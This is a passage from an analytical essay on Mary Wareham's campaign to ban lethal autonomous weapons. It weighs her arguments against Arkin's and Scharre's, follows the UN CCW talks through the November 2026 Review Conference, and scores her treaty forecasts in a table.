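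The campaign used the term "digital dehumanisation" for its wider worry about systems that process people as data and sort them into categories. Wareham feared that someone could use such a system to attack an entire group. She thought the campaign now had to discuss the "broader digital landscape" as well as control over force. This wider focus probably helped it reach people who care about privacy or border surveillance, though a weapons treaty would do little about either.

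### Arkin's objection

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, toured New Zealand in 2015 to argue that using robots in war could save soldiers' lives and reduce civilian casualties, according to RNZ's *Killer Robots* (2015).

Wareham accepted that armies would lose fewer soldiers if they sent fewer into battle. She objected that there is never a "clean battlefield", because civilians always end up there, especially when armies fight in towns.

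Arkin's claim about civilians is more surprising, but it is plausible. A frightened soldier may shoot at a figure in a doorway before finding out who it is. An army can accept losing a robot, so it could program the robot to wait.

On SafeGround, Wareham said that "a couple of roboticists", whom she did not name, had wanted to program the laws of war into a machine. She said that those laws were written for humans and that machines would not interpret them. She didn't think anyone believed an ethical killer robot was possible. Even if it was, she said, armies would have "the stupid autonomous weapon systems" before the clever ones. She called the technology unproven and wanted to deal with it before it reached the battlefield.

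The point about crude systems is the strongest part of this reply. Simple weapons are cheaper and easier to build, and an army under pressure is unlikely to wait for more careful designs. But this only concerns which weapons will arrive first. Someone who accepted it could ask for a ban on crude systems alone, or a moratorium until better ones had passed some test, while Wareham wanted a permanent ban on both.

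A machine that does not understand the law might still kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, and Arkin's case depends only on that comparison. Wareham did not say what evidence would change her mind. A ban on development would also make that evidence hard to get, since nobody could build the weapon to test it. She could rely on her moral objection instead, but she would then have to accept that the ban might lead to some civilian deaths.

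She gave another answer in 2024, when the ABC put the precision argument to her. She said people had justified anti-personnel landmines in the same way, and the result was an indiscriminate weapon that armies used widely. The example is a good reason to distrust manufacturers' promises, but it is weaker as a comparison, because Arkin's robot is supposed to tell people apart and a landmine can't.

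### Radio and press before 2020

In her first weeks at her new post, Wareham talked on New Zealand radio about the difficulty of persuading governments to give up weapons, according to RNZ's *Ideas for 2 December 2012* (2012). RNZ spoke to her again in May 2014, in Geneva, during the first UN meeting on killer robots. In RNZ's *Deadly tech* (2019), she said that New Zealand's stance disappointed her and that the country lacked political leadership on the issue. She had been complaining about this since at least April 2015, the date of "New Zealand Sits Out the Killer Robots Debate", an article listed on her Human Rights Watch page.

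Her background may explain why she expected more. She told Topol that she joined marches against nuclear weapons in Wellington at 11. In 1987 New Zealand became a nuclear-free zone by law, and although the United States cut military ties, New Zealand did not become the pariah that Washington had threatened to make it. Wareham concluded that "it is possible to take a principled stance".

Wareham told RNZ's general audience that today's armed drones were "just the Model T", a reference to the early mass-produced Ford. She added that fully autonomous weapons were "not here yet" and that, as far as the campaign knew, Israel's armed border robots still had a person either making the decision or able to intervene.

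Topol's BuzzFeed profile is the most revealing of the press pieces, because she doubted that the campaign could succeed and kept telling Wareham so. During the Geneva talks in spring 2016, an Israeli-made Harop drone hit a bus in Nagorno-Karabakh and killed seven people. The Harop normally targets radars, and nobody Topol spoke to knew whether a person was guiding it. "We're not saying it's a killer robot," Wareham said. When Topol asked whether the campaign now had its first victims, Wareham wasn't sure.

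She then explained that she was cautious because campaigners were nervous about getting the talks started and governments were nervous about their existing weapons. "But if you start off like that you can't get anywhere," she said of pointing to such cases. So when Wareham told later interviewers that the ban was about future weapons, her choice was partly tactical. It kept the United States and others in the talks, but it left the campaign with no casualties to show the public, the weakness that Scharre identified two years later. Wareham suggested representing "future victims" at the next UN meeting, perhaps with shadows.

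In *Should Robots Have a License to Kill?*, Intagliata reported for Scientific American that Wareham cited a 26-country poll at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in February 2019. In the poll, 61 per cent of adults opposed killer robots, up from 56 per cent two years before. Opposition was strong among both men and women, though men were more likely to favour the weapons. A poll like this counts the people who object when asked, which is a weaker form of opposition than the public anger that helped to ban landmines.

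### Weapons already in use

In 2024 Wareham told the ABC that in 2012 she had been working on a pre-emptive ban, and that now "we are dealing with the pressures of developments and proliferation". The ABC also reported her saying that autonomous weapon systems were in use in Ukraine and Gaza.

In June 2024 Human Rights Watch (2024) wrote that loitering munitions, which circle in search of a target before attacking, had been in use since 2020 in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Ukraine and elsewhere. It described them as "not completely autonomous", since human operators still chose the targets and supervised the attacks. Ingvild Bode, a researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, told the ABC that some Ukrainian commanders claimed to use such weapons without direct human control, but that outsiders could not check this because an attack looks the same whether or not a person approved it. She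 also said that the munitions once attacked only radars but now attacked vehicles and people.

Wareham said there were disturbing reports of the Israeli military using digital tools to generate targets in Gaza, but that these were tools and not autonomous weapons. This use is very close to what she had warned Google about in 2018, when she feared that software for finding objects would be used to find targets. Yet a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not obviously cover such tools, as long as a person approves each strike.

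Heather Roff raised this difficulty in 2016, when she told Topol that a weapon which used facial recognition to hunt someone a human had selected would count as semi-autonomous, and that the campaign did not address this "big grey area". Wareham's requirement that control be meaningful partly answers her, since it rules out a hurried operator who only rubber-stamps a computer's list. But the operator's working conditions, rather than the weapon, would then break the rule.

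## Wareham's treaty forecasts and the diplomatic record

### Why a treaty could be quick

In July 2018 Ariel Conn asked whether the talks were slow or whether banning a weapon normally took this long. "Look at nuclear weapons," Wareham replied. She did not want to wait 20 years and then negotiate a non-proliferation treaty between the few countries that had autonomous weapons and the many that did not.

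Wareham told the Future of Life Institute that the campaign couldn't "put a timeline on" a treaty, but that states could negotiate one in 2019 if they agreed on a negotiating mandate at the end of 2018. She also said that negotiations lasting longer than a year or two might produce nothing.

She reasoned that building political will takes longer than drafting a treaty. By her count, governments had held five meetings in four years, or about five weeks of talks. The campaign did most of its work between meetings, in parliaments and ministries, because diplomats need instructions from their capitals before they can act. Scharre gave a similar count and blamed the slow pace partly on "deliberate obstinacy" by states that wanted to delay.

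The two treaties Wareham had worked on support her point about speed. Canada invited governments to write a landmine treaty in October 1996, and they adopted the text the following September. The cluster munitions treaty took about 15 months, from February 2007 to May 2008. But in both cases the governments leading the process already wanted a ban, and objectors could not stop them. In Geneva, both the mandate and the treaty text require consensus, so a state that agrees to negotiate without wanting a result can still hold up the drafting. Her reasoning therefore fits a treaty process among willing states much better than the talks she was discussing.

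### The 2021 deadline and the ways out

By September 2020 Wareham sounded more certain. "There will be an international treaty," she told SafeGround. The open questions, she said, were where states would negotiate it, how strong it would be and who would join. Around the same time she told Collective 20 that there was a lot more work to do, "but I do think that we're close". She did not name a year in either interview.

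Wareham set the Review Conference at the end of 2021 as the deadline for the Geneva talks. If states can't adopt a new protocol there, she said, "oftentimes that's the moment to leave". She added that the decision belonged to like-minded governments, not to the campaign.

Wareham described two alternative routes to a treaty. The first was a UN General Assembly resolution, the route that had led to the Arms Trade Treaty and the treaty banning nuclear weapons. She disliked the limited access it gave campaigners, and warned that hostile states could weaken the text and then refuse to sign it. The second was a stand-alone process like those for landmines and cluster munitions. She said this might take a while to launch, but states would then have to adopt the treaty within 18 months, before committed officials and politicians moved on to other jobs. The venue hardly mattered to her, as she had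 seen governments negotiate in a football stadium in Dublin and a conference hall in Oslo.

Both routes need governments to lead them, and Wareham admitted that no core group of states was ready to do so. She was trying to win over a "movable middle" that included Canada, Norway, Germany, France and the United Kingdom. This lack of leadership is hard to reconcile with her describing a treaty as close. She may have expressed confidence partly to encourage supporters, since few people volunteer for a campaign if its leader expects it to fail.

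### Russia, the United States, Israel and China

In 2018 Wareham named Israel, Russia and the United States as the states blocking progress, and said all three called it premature to decide where the talks should lead. No government said it wanted killer robots, though Israel and the United States wanted to discuss their possible benefits. She thought Russia was especially likely to block consensus.

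Her view of the United States was more mixed. She told Collective 20 that the Obama administration had allowed the talks to begin and had put them in the CCW "because they thought they could control it". It had also helped broker agreements and met campaigners at length. The first Trump administration seemed disengaged, and UN diplomats thanked her for not pushing it too hard because they feared a worse result if it took an interest.

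In 2018 China endorsed a ban, but only on using the weapons. The campaign listed China as a supporter with an asterisk, the first it had given any country. A ban on use alone would let a government build and stockpile the weapons, and so be ready to break the ban. Wareham still thought China's position was significant, because China considered existing law insufficient, while the other permanent members of the UN Security Council did not want a new treaty. In 2020 she wondered how sincere China was and whether it would join negotiations on a pre-emptive ban.

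### Whether a treaty would hold

Scharre doubted that states would obey a ban even if they signed one. Countries have armed forces because they don't trust each other, he said, and they don't trust international law to restrain their rivals. Each would fear that the others were cheating, which is hard to check with autonomous weapons.

Wareham told SafeGround that the number of signatories mattered less than their commitment and the clarity of the treaty. She conceded that it was "still challenging" to say the campaign could succeed without the United States, Russia and China, all of which it wanted to include.

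Scharre's survey of past bans partly supports her. He counted the landmine and cluster munitions treaties among the bans that had largely worked, and said very few bans have universal compliance. He also thought legal force mattered less than people assume, since states have broken binding treaties in wartime and have sometimes respected unwritten limits.

Scharre shared Wareham's concern for clarity. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain both tried to avoid bombing cities. In Scharre's account, a German bomber strayed off course and hit central London by mistake, Churchill had Berlin bombed in return, and Hitler announced the Blitz. This suggests that a limit may not last long if one side can cross it by accident.

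Scharre has the stronger case on the great powers. The landmine treaty did a lot of good without the United States, Russia or China because many other countries used mines. If a few major powers build most of the advanced autonomous weapons, a treaty those powers don't join would not restrict those weapons and could influence their owners only through stigma. Such a treaty becomes more useful as cheap autonomous drones spread to smaller armies, since it would bind more of the countries that might buy them.

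Scharre also thought the talks had begun with the wrong question. In his view, asking governments whether they wanted a ban led many to commit to a position before they knew what they were opposing. He would have first asked what role people should play in decisions to kill, and then "what kind of piece of paper" to write the answer on.

### The talks from 2018 to 2025

States did not agree on a mandate in 2018 or at the Review Conference of December 2021. The conference told the expert group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to the United Nations (2022). Wareham had suggested leaving after such a failure, but the states that wanted a treaty stayed.

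In November 2023 governments agreed on a new task for the group, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be a binding treaty or a political declaration, so governments could work on the content and postpone the argument over its legal force. This approach was very close to what Scharre had recommended.

Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, which passed resolutions on autonomous weapons in December 2023, 2024 and 2025 and held informal consultations in 2025. None of this started a separate treaty process. In *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the assembly sent the subject back to Geneva, asking the CCW's members to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The draft had the support of a large majority, 156 states, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025).

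UN secretary-general António Guterres had set 2026 as his target. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes this as a deadline for launching negotiations and also reports that he had hoped for a legally binding deal that year, but countries achieved neither.

### The text of September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it to diplomats the following week. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of that meeting, quotes him as saying that the group met formally for 30 days over three years. That is ten days a year, compared with about six in the period Wareham had complained about. The extra time helped governments agree on a text, but they still disagreed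 about whether to turn it into law.

The text describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is and affirms that the existing law of war applies to such weapons. It requires control and human judgement to ensure that users comply with the law, and lists measures to reduce risks and hold people accountable. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

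Austria told the meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Panama regretted the absence of ethical considerations and practical guidance on human control. France wanted more work on limiting a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. Governments that fought this hard over a text with no legal force would probably not draft a binding one quickly.

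Russia said that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. It also claimed "big advantages" for the weapons, which Wareham said it had not been keen to discuss in 2018. The United States asked for several more years of technical work. China welcomed the text and hoped for a mandate that everyone could accept. This did not answer Wareham's question about whether China was sincere.

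Some treaty supporters were also reluctant to leave the CCW. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the subject elsewhere because it thought separate forums would deepen divisions. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument within the convention and was willing to combine it with non-binding parts.

### From a ban to prohibitions and regulations

On the 2018 podcast, Docherty rejected regulation because she thought users would not follow the rules. Eight years later, she told the expert group that a "structure of prohibitions and regulations" was a valuable framework, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). She still wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, but was willing to leave that for the negotiations.

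Part of the change comes from the definition. The campaign defined a fully autonomous weapon as one without meaningful human control, so it could ask states to ban all such weapons. The GGE on LAWS draft, as of December 2025, instead describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This could include a missile defence system that Wareham would have exempted, or Scharre's tank-hunting missile with a short search time, which he thought left a person in control of the target. Few governments would ban all of these, so a treaty with this definition has to prohibit some weapons and limit others.

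Wareham's position already included some regulation, since in 2020 she described limits on time, area and targets for weapons that would stay legal. Guterres also favoured a mix of prohibitions and regulations, which campaigners call a two-tier approach.

The change still has drawbacks. An army that may own an autonomous weapon as long as the weapon stays within a certain area can ignore that limit in a war, as Docherty had warned. The mix is also more complicated than a ban, and both Scharre and Wareham thought a treaty should be clear. But a complete ban on development was never likely to win over countries already producing such weapons, and with some of the weapons perhaps in use, it had become hard to defend calling a ban "pre-emptive".

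### The Review Conference of November 2026

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. This was a change for New Zealand, Wareham's own country, which she had criticised for its lack of leadership on the subject. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

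Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, Monday 16 November, and delegates had to continue informally. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Israel, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted binding rules. All three states that Wareham had named in 2018 were therefore still opposed.

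Løvold described how the proposal shrank. It began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. During Friday night, the protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

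Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any kind of negotiations. This fits Wareham's 2018 remark that progress depends on capitals, but campaigners can do very little in Moscow. In 2020 she said the coalition's member there was a single activist working in "quite trying circumstances".

The final decision is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the expert group will report in 2028. States also agreed to "elaborate" in 2021, but an instrument is more definite than the "possible measures" they referred to then. Julien Thoni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, told AFP (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026) that the work should establish which weapons the law of war can forbid and which it can regulate. But states have not decided whether the instrument will be binding, and any of them can still block it.

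### Forecasts and outcomes

| Date | What Wareham said | Condition | Position after November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | States could negotiate a treaty in 2019 | A mandate by the end of 2018 | Not tested: no mandate |
| July 2018 | Negotiations lasting over a year or two risk producing nothing | Negotiations begin | Not tested: none began |
| 2020 | "I do think that we're close" to a treaty | None | Wrong: no treaty or negotiations six years later |
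| September 2020 | The 2021 Review Conference is the deadline; failure is often the moment to leave | None | States missed the deadline and stayed |
| September 2020 | A stand-alone process must finish within 18 months | States start one | Not tested: none began |
| September 2020 | A treaty will come | None, and no date | Open |

Wareham was clearly wrong only when she said a treaty was close. Her 2018 forecast counts as neither a failure nor a success, because it depended on a mandate that states never gave. Eight years of talks without a mandate support her view that governments' unwillingness is the main obstacle, but they don't show that willing governments could finish a treaty in a year.

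Her advice to leave the CCW is also untested. Its supporters can point out that staying after 2021 produced five more years of talks and no negotiations. Those who stayed can answer that they got an agreed text, which any later treaty could borrow from, and kept the major military powers involved. Their argument is weaker because those powers removed so much from the text.

Wareham's forecast that a treaty is inevitable is almost impossible to disprove because it has no date. A better test is whether governments now take one of the two routes she described. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Max Tegmark urged frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". The General Assembly already had autonomous weapons on the agenda of the session that opened in September 2026. The seven states behind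 the November proposal could become the core group that Wareham lacked in 2020, but they would have to be willing to write a treaty without Russia and the United States. So far they have only proposed to negotiate with them.
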